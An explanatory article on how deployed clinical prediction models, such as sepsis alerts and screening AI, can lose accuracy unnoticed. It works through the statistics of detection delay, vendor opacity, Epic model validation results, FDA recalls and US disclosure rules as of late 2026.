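# Hidden failure in deployed clinical AI: how long harm goes unnoticed and how to set stop conditions

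## Why a clinical prediction model can fail unnoticed

A clinical prediction model is software that turns patient data into a risk score or a finding that clinicians act on. Some models are regression formulas that add up a handful of weighted measurements; others are built with machine learning and may use hundreds of inputs. Hospitals use them to warn of sepsis (the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection), identify inpatients who are getting worse, mark suspicious areas on scans and estimate who will fall ill years from now. A model can keep producing plausible scores long after they have become inaccurate. The latency of harm is the time from when a model begins to harm patients to when that harm stops, and the hospital committee that allows the model to run is responsible for keeping it short.

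Predictive models are now common in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which uses a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, reports that 69% had them. Inpatient risk scores are the most common kind, ahead of scores for high-risk outpatients (59% of hospitals) and help with reading images (55%). In 2024, 70.7% of hospitals with machine-learning models had tested all or most of them locally for accuracy, and 58.1% monitored them after go-live, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. These figures are self-reported and generous. The following year's form, the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), lets a hospital count a test on data from anywhere in its health system. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation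 common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*, which draws on interviews with 27 health leaders, reports that some of them use "validation" to mean only that the workflow runs.

### One patient, from the record to the bedside

Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients a month for sepsis, and 40 of them develop it. One of the 40 is a 71-year-old woman who had bowel surgery two days ago. At ten in the morning, a nurse measures her temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure and enters them in the electronic record. An hour later, the laboratory adds her white-cell count. The model collects these values, fills in a stand-in for any that are missing, and computes a 20% risk of sepsis.

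The patient's score is above 15%, the hospital's alert threshold, so the model sends an alert to the nurse in charge, who looks at the patient and calls a doctor. The doctor orders blood cultures and antibiotics, or decides that the patient's pulse is high because she is in pain. Some days later, somebody enters the final diagnosis. This entry is the outcome label, the record of what happened to the patient, which the hospital can use to check the prediction.

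How a model delivers its output affects how a fault could come to light, because someone sees an interrupting alert, while a score on a chart may go unseen. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes Sepsis Watch at Duke University, a model with 86 input variables that recalculates every five minutes and puts high-risk patients on a dashboard for the rapid response nurses. At the University of California, San Diego, a sepsis model called COMPOSER alerts the patient's nurse within the record, on average 1.65 times per nurse per month. Other systems leave the score on a chart until someone looks, rank patients on a worklist, open a set of suggested orders or page a whole team.

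Almost every link in this chain can change while the model stays the same. The laboratory may buy a new analyser, the nurses may get a new charting form, or the hospital may start admitting a different kind of patient.

### The terms for judging a model

In the examples below, the invented hospital's model flags 100 of its 1,000 patients each month, and 30 of those 100 develop sepsis.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
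|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUROC) | How well a model ranks patients: the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores above a random patient without it | At an AUROC of 0.80, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 80 of 100 such pairs; 0.50 is a coin toss |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies | Of 100 patients given 20%, about 20 develop sepsis |
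| Sensitivity | The share of patients with the condition whom the model flags | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | The share of flagged patients who have the condition | 30 of 100, or 30% |
| Drift | Change over time in patients, data recording or care that alters how well an unchanged model works | After a change of laboratory equipment, sensitivity falls from 75% to 50% |
| Hidden confounding | Reliance on a factor that tracks the outcome in the training data but is not a sound basis for the decision | In the training data 60% of sepsis patients were already on antibiotics, against 10% of the others, so the model scores the drug |
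| Label lag | The delay between a prediction and the availability of its outcome label | Score on 1 March, final diagnosis on 11 March: ten days |

A model's calibration can worsen while its discrimination stays the same. Suppose a fault halves every score in the invented hospital. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC does not change. But the woman of 71 now scores 10%, below the threshold of 15%, and no alert goes out. A monthly report that gave only the AUROC would not reveal the fault.

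A score can also do well on one measure and poorly on the other with real patients. In 2019 a New Zealand team used data from 360,140 patients to test a British score for the risk of death after surgery. According to Libnanews' *Risk after surgery*, the score ranked the patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.906, but its percentages did not fit the New Zealand population.

### Why nothing visibly breaks

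A prediction model that has lost its accuracy still returns a score for every patient, on time and in the usual place on the screen. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, calls this "silent performance degradation", in which the predictions keep coming although the inputs and outputs have lost their clinical meaning. An IT department that checks only whether the server is running and the scores are arriving will find nothing wrong.

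A single wrong score does not prove that a model is faulty. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 5% risk, about five of them will fall ill, and each case on its own will look like bad luck. Only a count over many patients can distinguish bad luck from a faulty model, and bedside staff do not see many patients.

If the model's sensitivity at the invented hospital drops from 75% to 50%, it misses 20 of the 40 sepsis patients each month instead of 10. If it still flags 100 patients, the nurses' workload stays the same. With ten wards of four cases each, a ward now averages two misses a month instead of one. But when the model was sound, each case had a one-in-four chance of being missed, so a ward had two or more misses in about 26% of months by chance alone. A charge nurse who sees two misses in a month therefore has little reason to suspect the software.

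Staff can easily overlook the patients a sepsis model misses. A nurse who responds to a false alert sees the error, but a missed patient produces no alert. She gets ordinary care and becomes sicker some hours later, and staff treat her sepsis as they did before the hospital had a model. If she dies, they can attribute the death to her illness rather than the software, because she was already sick and some patients with an infected abdomen die even when they get antibiotics promptly.

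Faults that make a model send more alerts are easier to notice. Amusa and colleagues list one such deployment, a sepsis model that was temporarily switched off because its alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic. But extra alerts reveal a fault only if staff are paying attention to them. At two Duke hospitals, an alert built on the National Early Warning Score, a simple points score for vital signs, fired 175,357 times in a year, and nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. Staff who already ignore most alerts will hardly notice a further fall in positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct.

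Even experienced clinicians may not overrule a bad score. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 framework for clinicians, warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to the algorithm even when one's own judgment would have been correct. A fault may also affect only some patients, such as those from one nursing home or those scanned on one machine. *From model failure to system harm* notes that subgroup audits can reveal gaps in performance or calibration that an average hides.

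### Faults present from the first day and faults that develop later

Some models are wrong for a hospital from the day they go live, and hidden confounding is one cause. The model in the table, which uses antibiotics as an input, will do well on its developer's test data because those patients came from the same wards as the training patients and were treated under the same prescribing habits. In use, it mostly flags patients whom a doctor has already recognised and begun to treat, and it performs worst on those who needed the warning. Kopanitsa cites earlier work by Zech and colleagues in which a pneumonia detector had picked up features of the hospital where the X-ray was taken. Its performance differed widely between hospitals despite strong results where it was developed.

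The other cause is poor transfer. A model based on sound factors can still be unsuited to a new hospital where the patients, tests or definitions differ. The problem is especially bad for sepsis, because hospitals define it in several ways and models trained on one definition do poorly under another. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* says that testing on the wrong population "can appear falsely successful" and gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product from the largest US vendor of hospital records. *From Algorithm to Bedside* goes further and says that testing on held-out data from the developer's own source almost always overstates a model's real-world performance.

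With drift, conditions change after the model has passed its tests. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group at the UK's medicines and devices regulator and sorts drift by what has changed. Here, *X* stands for the inputs and *y* for the outcome.

- **Covariate drift** is a change in P(*X*), the distribution of the inputs. In one retrospective evaluation, a software update to the mammography equipment altered the images enough to triple the rate at which an AI system recalled women for further tests. Nobody had touched the AI.
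- **Target drift** is a change in P(*y*), how common the outcome is or how staff label it. COVID-19 did this to pneumonia.
- **Concept drift** is a change in P(*y*|*X*), the chance of the outcome given the same inputs. If a new guideline lowers the blood-sugar level that counts as diabetes, some patients become cases overnight with the same measurements as the day before.

The group counts differences between places as drift, along with changes over time, so a sepsis model used in a hospital that defines sepsis differently falls under target drift. That is statistically reasonable, but a committee does better to keep the two apart, because they call for different checks. Monitoring compares this month with an earlier one, so a model that was wrong from the start produces a flat line, which looks like stability. Only a test against the hospital's own outcomes will expose the problem, ideally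 before go-live. Monitoring is the right check for changes over time, when the test before go-live was accurate but its result has gone out of date.

Nobody can yet say with confidence how common drift is across hospitals. The most detailed recent evidence is Kopanitsa's study of four models in one large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months. All four met their acceptance criteria before deployment, then performed worse in routine use with the same software and thresholds, although a diagnostic aid for outpatient clinics declined only slightly. In the first six months, the sepsis model's AUROC barely moved, from 0.80 to 0.79, while its calibration was already getting worse. The AUROC later fell to 0.75. A committee monitoring only the AUROC could have missed the early decline. Because the four systems were anonymous and came from a single organisation, the study cannot establish a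 rate for hospitals in general. It also measured the models' accuracy, not harm to patients.

### The five stages of latency

Whichever kind of fault it is, the harm runs on until five things have happened.

1. **The fault begins** to affect patients. For hidden confounding and poor transfer this is the day of go-live. For drift it may be a date that nobody wrote down.
2. **Evidence exists** somewhere in the hospital's data. A missing input leaves a trace at once, but proof that predictions were wrong has to wait for the outcome labels. In Kopanitsa's four systems the usual label lag was 24 to 72 hours for deterioration on the ward, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for a risk estimate from scans and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed outpatient diagnosis.
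3. **Someone sees it.** Evidence in a database helps no patient until a person runs the query and recognises a fault in the result.
4. **Someone decides.** That person, or whoever has the authority, has to judge that the evidence is strong enough to act on.
5. **The model stops.** The alerts disappear from the screens, on every ward and in every copy of the software.

On 1 March, the invented hospital's laboratory starts to file white-cell counts under a new code. The model no longer finds them and uses a normal value for every patient, so its sensitivity drops to 50%. By 15 March the first affected patients have a final diagnosis in the record. An analyst notices the drop on 1 July while preparing the half-yearly report. The committee votes on 20 July to switch the model off, and the IT department does so on 3 August. The latency of harm is 155 days, and at ten extra missed patients a month,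 about 50 more people have gone without a warning. The label lag accounts for 14 of those days. For another 108 days, the evidence was in the database but nobody checked it.

A model that predicts events years ahead is hard to check because the outcomes take years to arrive. A score for the ten-year risk of heart disease needs ten years for its full set of outcomes. The error in QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator used in British general practice, lasted from 2009 to 2016, so it ended before any of the affected predictions had run its full term.

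## Estimating how long a failure would stay hidden

A committee can estimate the latency of harm before a model goes live by adding up four waiting times:

latency = label lag + time to gather enough cases + wait for the next review + time to decide

accumulated harm = latency × extra patients harmed per month

The hospital already knows most of what it needs for the estimate, such as how many cases it sees, how often the committee meets and how long its last decision took. It only has to choose how large a loss of accuracy it wants to catch. It should not expect the vendor to have done this work. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

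### A worked estimate

Suppose this time that the invented hospital's model catches 60% of the 40 sepsis cases a month at go-live, and a fault then lowers its sensitivity to 45%. The model would flag 18 cases a month instead of 24, so six more patients a month would go without a warning.

One month of data cannot establish this. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) gives a formula that links the number of cases to the margin of error. With 40 cases and a true sensitivity of 60%, the margin is about 15 percentage points either way, so measured sensitivity could fall to 45% in a month by chance even if the model is sound.

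The simplest remedy is a fixed-sample test, in which the hospital decides beforehand how many cases to collect and tests once it has them. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the model is sound, counting apparent rises as well as falls (a "two-sided" test), and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to 45% (the test's "power"). The usual approximation is:

cases needed = (1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55))² ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 85

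The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. At 40 cases a month, the hospital needs 2.1 months to collect 85.

The last diagnoses take another half a month to reach the record. The committee meets every three months, so a finding waits 1.5 months on average for the next meeting. Investigating, voting and switching the model off take one more month. The total is about 5 months, so at six extra patients a month, about 31 go without a warning.

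About 13 of those 31 (15% of 85 cases) have to occur before there is enough evidence of a failure. The other 18 occur during the three months of label lag, waiting and deciding, which the hospital can shorten. If the committee met monthly and acted within a week, the total would drop to about 20.

A smaller fall in sensitivity takes longer to detect, and the total harm is no lower. If sensitivity drops only to 52.5%, the model misses three extra patients a month instead of six, but the test needs about 339 cases to detect the drop. The latency grows to 11.5 months, and the total number of extra missed patients rises to 34.

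The estimate is optimistic in three ways. A test with 80% power fails to detect the fall one time in five, and waiting for another quarterly meeting then means 18 more missed patients. The calculation also starts counting cases on the day the fault begins. Nobody knows that date at the time, so a real batch of 85 cases may include some from before the fault, which would make the fall look smaller. Finally, the calculation assumes the original 60% is exact. If that figure also comes from a sample, the hospital needs about 173 cases from before the fault and 173 from after it, and collecting the second batch alone takes 4.3 months.

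A committee may also be willing to tolerate some loss. Dolin and colleagues build this into the test by having the hospital name an acceptable drop in performance and look for evidence that the real drop exceeds it. This prevents alarms over trivial changes, but it requires more cases. If the invented hospital tolerates a fall of five points, it has to distinguish 45% from 55% rather than from 60%, which takes about 195 cases, or nearly five months of collecting.

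### Small hospitals and small groups wait longest

The test needs 85 cases in every setting, so the time to gather them depends on how many patients fall ill. The table repeats the estimate for a hospital a fifth the size and for a subgroup, such as people on dialysis, that makes up a tenth of the large hospital's patients. The figures in all three columns are invented.

| | Whole hospital | Hospital a fifth the size | Subgroup with a tenth of the patients |
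|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases a month | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Label lag (months) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Time to gather 85 cases (months) | 2.1 | 10.6 | 21.3 |
| Wait for the next review (months) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Time to decide (months) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Latency (months)** | **about 5** | **about 14** | **about 24** |
| Extra missed patients a month | 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| **Extra missed patients in all** | **31** | **16** | **15** |

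The small hospital's total of 16 is lower than 31, but it comes from a fifth as many patients. Five such hospitals with the same faulty model would miss about 82 extra patients between them if each watched only its own cases, compared with 31 if they pooled their cases and decided together.

Detecting the failure in the subgroup takes two years even when someone is checking that subgroup separately. If nobody is, and the fault affects only that tenth of the patients, the hospital's overall sensitivity falls from 60% to 58.5%. Detecting so small a change would take about 8,400 cases, or more than 17 years, which is longer than the hospital is likely to keep the software.

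If ten subgroups are tested separately at the 5% level, a sound model will set off at least one false alarm in about 40% of rounds. Tightening each test to 0.5% fixes this, but each subgroup then needs about 144 cases, which take three years to collect at four cases a month. A committee therefore has to pick the few subgroups it has most reason to worry about.

Rare conditions, like small hospitals, make it take longer to collect enough cases. Monti and colleagues divide the number of cases by the share of patients who have the condition, so at 4% the invented hospital must score 2,125 patients to see its 85 cases. Bujang and Adnan (2016), in *Requirements for Minimum Sample Size for Sensitivity and Specificity Analysis*, find that detecting a change from 50% to 70% takes 49 cases, which means 61 patients in a clinic where 80% have the disease and 980 where 5% do. Their rule of thumb of at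 least 300 subjects is unsuitable for sepsis, since 300 of the invented hospital's patients would include only 12 cases.

### Label lags from hours to ten years

For sepsis, the wait for cases is much longer than the wait for labels, but for other predictions the wait for labels is longer. The table combines the lags Kopanitsa lists for deployed products, those in the NHS guidance *Breast screening* (2024), and the ten-year window of a heart-risk score described in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk of cardiovascular disease* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017).

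| What the model predicts or detects | Outcome label | Label lag |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | Transfer to intensive care | Hours to days |
| Blocked brain artery on a scan | Neuroradiologist's final reading | Hours to days |
| Sepsis | Coded diagnosis or chart review | Days to weeks |
| Eye damage from diabetes | Specialist's grading of the photograph | Days to weeks |
| Breast cancer on a mammogram | Cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result | Up to 3 years |
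| Heart attack or stroke | The event itself | Up to 10 years |

A label that is available quickly can be unreliable. Kopanitsa notes that transfers to intensive care depend on hospital policy and that labels of deterioration are sensitive to capacity. When the unit is full, a patient who would otherwise have been transferred stays on the ward, and she appears in the record as if she never got worse.

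Hospitals can sometimes choose a shorter outcome window to get labels sooner, but then they have fewer cases. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* shows this trade-off for deaths after admission to intensive care. Its test set contained 339 deaths within 48 hours, 681 within seven days and 1,042 within 30 days. At those rates, a unit with 200 patients a month would need a year to see 85 deaths within 48 hours. With the 30-day window, it would admit enough patients in four months and have the last label a month later, so the longer window would be much faster. With 2,000 patients a month, the seven-day window would be the fastest of the three. This comparison assumes that 85 deaths would be enough for each window, although the model ranked patients better over 48 hours than over 30 days.

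Breast screening has the opposite problem: cases are plentiful, but labels arrive very slowly. In England, about 9 in every 1,000 women screened have a cancer detected at the appointment, and about 3 more have an interval cancer, diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screen. A service that screened 2,000 women a month would take less than four months to screen enough women to yield 85 cancers of either kind. But it counts interval cancers for 36 months after each screen, has up to six more months to enter the imaging data, and monitors the programme's sensitivity only once a year.

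Counting interval cancers too early makes screening results look too good. Scientist Live's *First UK data on breast cancers that occur between screenings* gives rates of 0.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after a normal screen, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third. If screening finds nine cancers per 1,000 women, a service that stopped counting after one year would put its sensitivity at 94%. After three years, the same mammogram readings would give a figure of 76%.

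Even a well-run trial has to wait for these labels. The Swedish MASAI trial enrolled nearly 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, all participants had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025. In January 2026, more than three years after the last woman enrolled, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI-supported method was no worse by the trial's standard. If the AI had been missing more cancers, the trial would have needed the same years of follow-up to count them.

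Routine programmes can add a long wait before results are published. *Interval Cancers in BreastScreen Aotearoa 1999–2007* (Taylor, Wall and Morrell, 2012) counted cancers in New Zealand that appeared within two years of a normal screen. The last of those two-year periods ended in 2009, and the report came out in June 2012.

A clinic with records going back ten years can test a new heart disease risk score on its past patients before deployment, instead of waiting ten years to discover that the score fits poorly. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk in China* tested an American risk score on 79,497 Chinese adults with a median follow-up of ten years and found that it overestimated men's risk by 34.9%. Testing on old records can't detect a fault that starts after deployment.

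Outcome monitoring detects nothing when labels take longer to arrive than the period under review. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier that was getting worse, with a detector set to fire when precision (another name for PPV) fell by more than 5%. The detector fired soon after the decline began when labels were instant, several steps later when they were a week late, and never when they were a month or a year late. The simulation covered only about five weeks, so labels delayed by a year could not have arrived before it ended, but a committee that meets every quarter has the same problem if its labels take more than a quarter to arrive. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which describes practice at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, recommends monitoring the model's inputs and predictions,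 which need no labels, when the prediction window is long, such as for the risk of death within six months.

### Which harms late discovery can still repair

How much delay a committee can tolerate depends on what a correction can still do for the patients already affected.

A missed statin prescription is the easiest omission to correct, but some patients may be harmed before anyone notices it. *Investigating the Agreement Between Cardiovascular Disease Risk Calculators Among People Diagnosed With Schizophrenia* explains that a ten-year QRISK3 risk of 10% or more counts as high. Doctors use that threshold in deciding when to offer treatment. Suppose a fault makes QRISK3 report 8% for 1,000 patients whose true risk is 12%, and none of them gets a statin. If the practice finds the fault after a year, it can write to all of them and offer the drug. Most will have lost only time. But about 12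 will have had a heart attack or stroke during the year, and if statins would have prevented a quarter of these, about three happened because treatment was delayed.

Three events a year may be tolerable while a practice waits for its annual review, but the number of patients also matters. If a calculator used across a country gives the same wrong score to 100,000 people, a year's delay leads to 300 events.

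When a cancer is found late, the hospital can recall and treat the woman, but this only partly repairs the harm because the tumour has had time to grow. In the MASAI group without AI, 89 of the interval cancers were invasive and 48 were at stage T2 or above, which usually means larger than two centimetres. A recall also cannot help everyone. *Breast screening* estimates that 80% of interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% were too subtle for most readers, and most readers would have caught the remaining 7%.

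A second reading could help more women the earlier it happens. If cancers missed by a faulty AI come to light at the pace Scientist Live reports, about four in five are still undiagnosed after one year and about two in five after two. After three years, the screening service has its complete set of labels but almost nobody left to recall, so waiting for full proof gives up most of the benefit of finding the fault.

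Discovering the failure after a patient has died of sepsis can protect only future patients. Suppose that one in ten of the extra missed patients at the invented hospital dies but would have lived with a warning. At six extra missed patients a month, the five-month latency leads to about three such deaths. If the committee sets its limit at one death, it can allow ten extra missed patients, a number the hospital reaches in 1.7 months.

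The fixed-sample test needs 2.1 months to gather its cases, so changing the meeting schedule cannot bring the delay within that limit. The committee could use sequential charts, which update as each case arrives and usually detect a large fall sooner. Or it could act on warning signs in the inputs before the outcomes are known. If neither is fast enough, the committee has to accept a higher limit or keep the model switched off.

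## Getting from the vendor what a hospital needs to judge the model

To estimate how long a failure would stay hidden, a committee has to know what the model predicts, which data it reads and when it last changed. A hospital that buys its model often knows little of this. Vendor opacity is the hospital's lack of information about a purchased model's training data, inputs, changes and measured performance. Vendors withhold some of these facts as trade secrets and have never measured others.

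### How each gap delays discovery

Suppose a vendor trained its sepsis model at large teaching hospitals with few patients over 85, then sold it to a hospital that admits many people from nursing homes. If the hospital's committee knew this about the training data, it would count nursing-home cases separately from the first day. Otherwise, it would have to guess which subgroups to watch, and if it guessed wrong, it might never notice the model failing on these patients.

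A hospital needs the vendor's written definition of the outcome to investigate a suspected fault. A sepsis model may predict a billing code, a doctor's diagnosis, or an order for both antibiotics and blood cultures. If the vendor promised a sensitivity of 60% and the hospital measures 45% by reviewing charts, the vendor can reply that the hospital is using a different definition of sepsis. The committee cannot check that reply without the written definition, and if the fault is real, six more patients go without a warning each month the dispute lasts.

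A list of the model's inputs and their codes can prevent some faults. With one, the invented hospital's IT department could have updated the link to the white-cell counts before the laboratory changed the code for those counts.

An unannounced update makes the hospital's own figures harder to interpret, because they can mix cases from before and after it. Suppose an update lowers sensitivity from 60% to 45%, and 40 of the 85 cases in the analyst's next batch came before the update. The batch will show a sensitivity of about 52%. Confirming a fall to 52% takes about four times as many cases as confirming a fall to 45%, so the analyst may well attribute it to chance. If the vendor had given her the date of the update, she would have counted only the cases after it.

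Results from other sites could save the hospital from waiting to gather its own cases. Suppose another customer found the same fault and told the vendor in April. If the vendor doesn't tell the hospital in our example, the hospital will still spend two months gathering cases while patients go without a warning.

### Epic's figures and other hospitals' results

Outside researchers have tested enough of Epic's predictive models to compare their results with the company's own figures. Epic has about 41% of the US inpatient market for electronic records and offers these models to its customers. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, gathered 22 studies that had tested the models on more than 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for the five models with more than one study.

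| Epic model | Studies | Pooled AUROC (95% interval) | Epic's own AUROC (95% interval) | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.63 and 0.85 |
| Sepsis Model | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83, no single figure | 0.54 and 0.72 |
| Unplanned Readmission Model | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | 0.51 and 0.76 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.71 and 0.82 |
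| Risk of Patient No-Show | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77, no interval | 0.58 and 0.65 |

Patel and colleagues classify the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models as performing below Epic's reported range, but the gaps differ greatly in size. A committee could reasonably ignore the readmission gap, because the two intervals meet at 0.73 after rounding, but not the sepsis gap. If each pair has one patient with sepsis and one without, a model with an AUROC of 0.65 gives the higher score to the patient without sepsis in about 35 of 100 pairs, against 17 to 24 on Epic's figures. The no-show model also did much worse than Epic reported, but Epic gave no interval to compare. The Deterioration Index performed about as well elsewhere as in Epic's own tests.

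A pooled figure poorly predicts the result at any one hospital, because results varied so much between sites. Patel and colleagues report an I² of at least 93% for every pooled model. I² estimates the share of variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance. A high I² is unsurprising with tens of thousands of patients at many sites, because chance causes little variation in samples that large. The last column of the table is therefore more useful to a committee. The sepsis model's lowest and highest results both come from a single network of nine hospitals.

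Some of the low results come from unusual groups, such as patients with COVID-19 or outpatients on intravenous antibiotics, and are weak evidence of how the model performs on a general ward. On the other hand, the published results could make the model look better than it is, since hospitals may be less inclined to publish poor ones. Most of the studies did not report calibration, so they don't show whether the percentages on the screen were right.

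Hospitals that use the same threshold can also get very different alerts. At a threshold of 45, the End-of-Life Care Index had a sensitivity of 63% among people with metastatic cancer and 23% among people aged 65 or over living in the community.

Epic's model briefs require institutional access, so outside researchers may be unable to read them. Epic's own performance figures come mostly from tests at one to three sites, and a hospital committee that uses one as its baseline can misread its first report. Suppose the brief gives an AUROC of 0.80 and the hospital measures 0.65 after three months. Without a local test from before go-live, the committee can't tell whether the model has recently got worse or never worked well at that hospital.

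Epic is now releasing second versions of its models that a hospital can refit to its own patients. For the sepsis model, it recommends using data from at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. The hypothetical hospital, with 1,000 scored patients a month, would need almost three years of records. Patel and colleagues found only one published external test of any version 2 model.

### Recalls and missing validation

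A hospital may also learn of a fault from a recall, which in the United States can be a software correction as well as a withdrawal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall database. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of authorisation. When the study ended, 59% of the 182 events were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

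Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require prospective testing on people. Lee and colleagues checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device mentioned any clinical validation. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and specialty. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told Healthcare Dive that companies skip clinical studies because the FDA does not require them. He suggested that the agency might revoke a clearance after five years if the device still has no public clinical data or proof that it works in practice.

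The study shows an association, and several things other than poor validation could contribute to it. A company may have tested its device without the test appearing in the FDA's summary. A company that skips testing may also be careless in other ways. And a recall depends on someone noticing the fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and had 92% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, or more hospitals may use them, so more people could find a fault.

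Lee and colleagues count three events if one fault leads to recalls of three devices. Their count leaves out software repairs that the manufacturer did not label as recalls. The 43% is probably too high as a guide to a device's whole life, because many of the devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for ten months can only have had an early recall.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found weaker evidence of a link between missing validation and recalls. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall over time, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. The link is plausible, but the evidence for it is still limited.

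A committee cannot rely on recalls to learn that a model is failing. In Ren and colleagues' data, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. If the invented hospital's model were faulty from go-live and the committee waited that long for a recall, about 90 extra patients would go without a warning. The absence of a recall is weak evidence that a model works, so the committee should ask the vendor for the validation report.

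### Why injury reports do not settle the cause

The FDA also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the three years or so before that, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. The later reports describe at least ten injured people, most of them allegedly hurt after the system showed the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument.

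Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It also said that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI with any injury.

Integra is right that the reports prove little. Their number rose from fewer than three a year to roughly 25, but they do not include the number of operations. If surgeons were using the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would have stayed about the same. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and the published versions often lack detail because trade secrets are redacted. Even a real rise could come from the tracking hardware or from surgeons beginning to rely too much on the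 screen. But for the same reasons, the reports cannot show that the AI is safe.

An investigator would need to know what the system displayed during each operation, which version was running and where the instrument actually was. Reuters could not review the surgeon's records or the material supporting one of the lawsuits because a court order protects them. It met a similar obstacle with 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one. That may well be correct, but the company declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, so nobody outside it can check.

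### The law in December 2026

US law still gives hospitals a right to some of the missing information, but that right ends on 28 December 2026. It comes from HTI-1, a rule of the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for electronic record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists revision dates and unsuitable uses.

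ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains that a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of its certified product must provide the tool's attributes, even if another company built it. HTI-1 does not require these attributes for an imaging model that a hospital buys separately.

On 28 October 2026, ONC published a final rule, HTI-5, that removes all the source attributes and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it kept its plan to abolish the AI disclosures. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC's reasons included developers' reports of little engagement from clinical users. Developers may still have to provide information under customer contracts, FDA requirements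 or anti-discrimination laws.

The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the disclosure criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians objected that HTI-5 would leave them to vet AI themselves, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. A committee should save a copy of every source attribute it can open before 28 December, as a dated record of what the vendor claimed.

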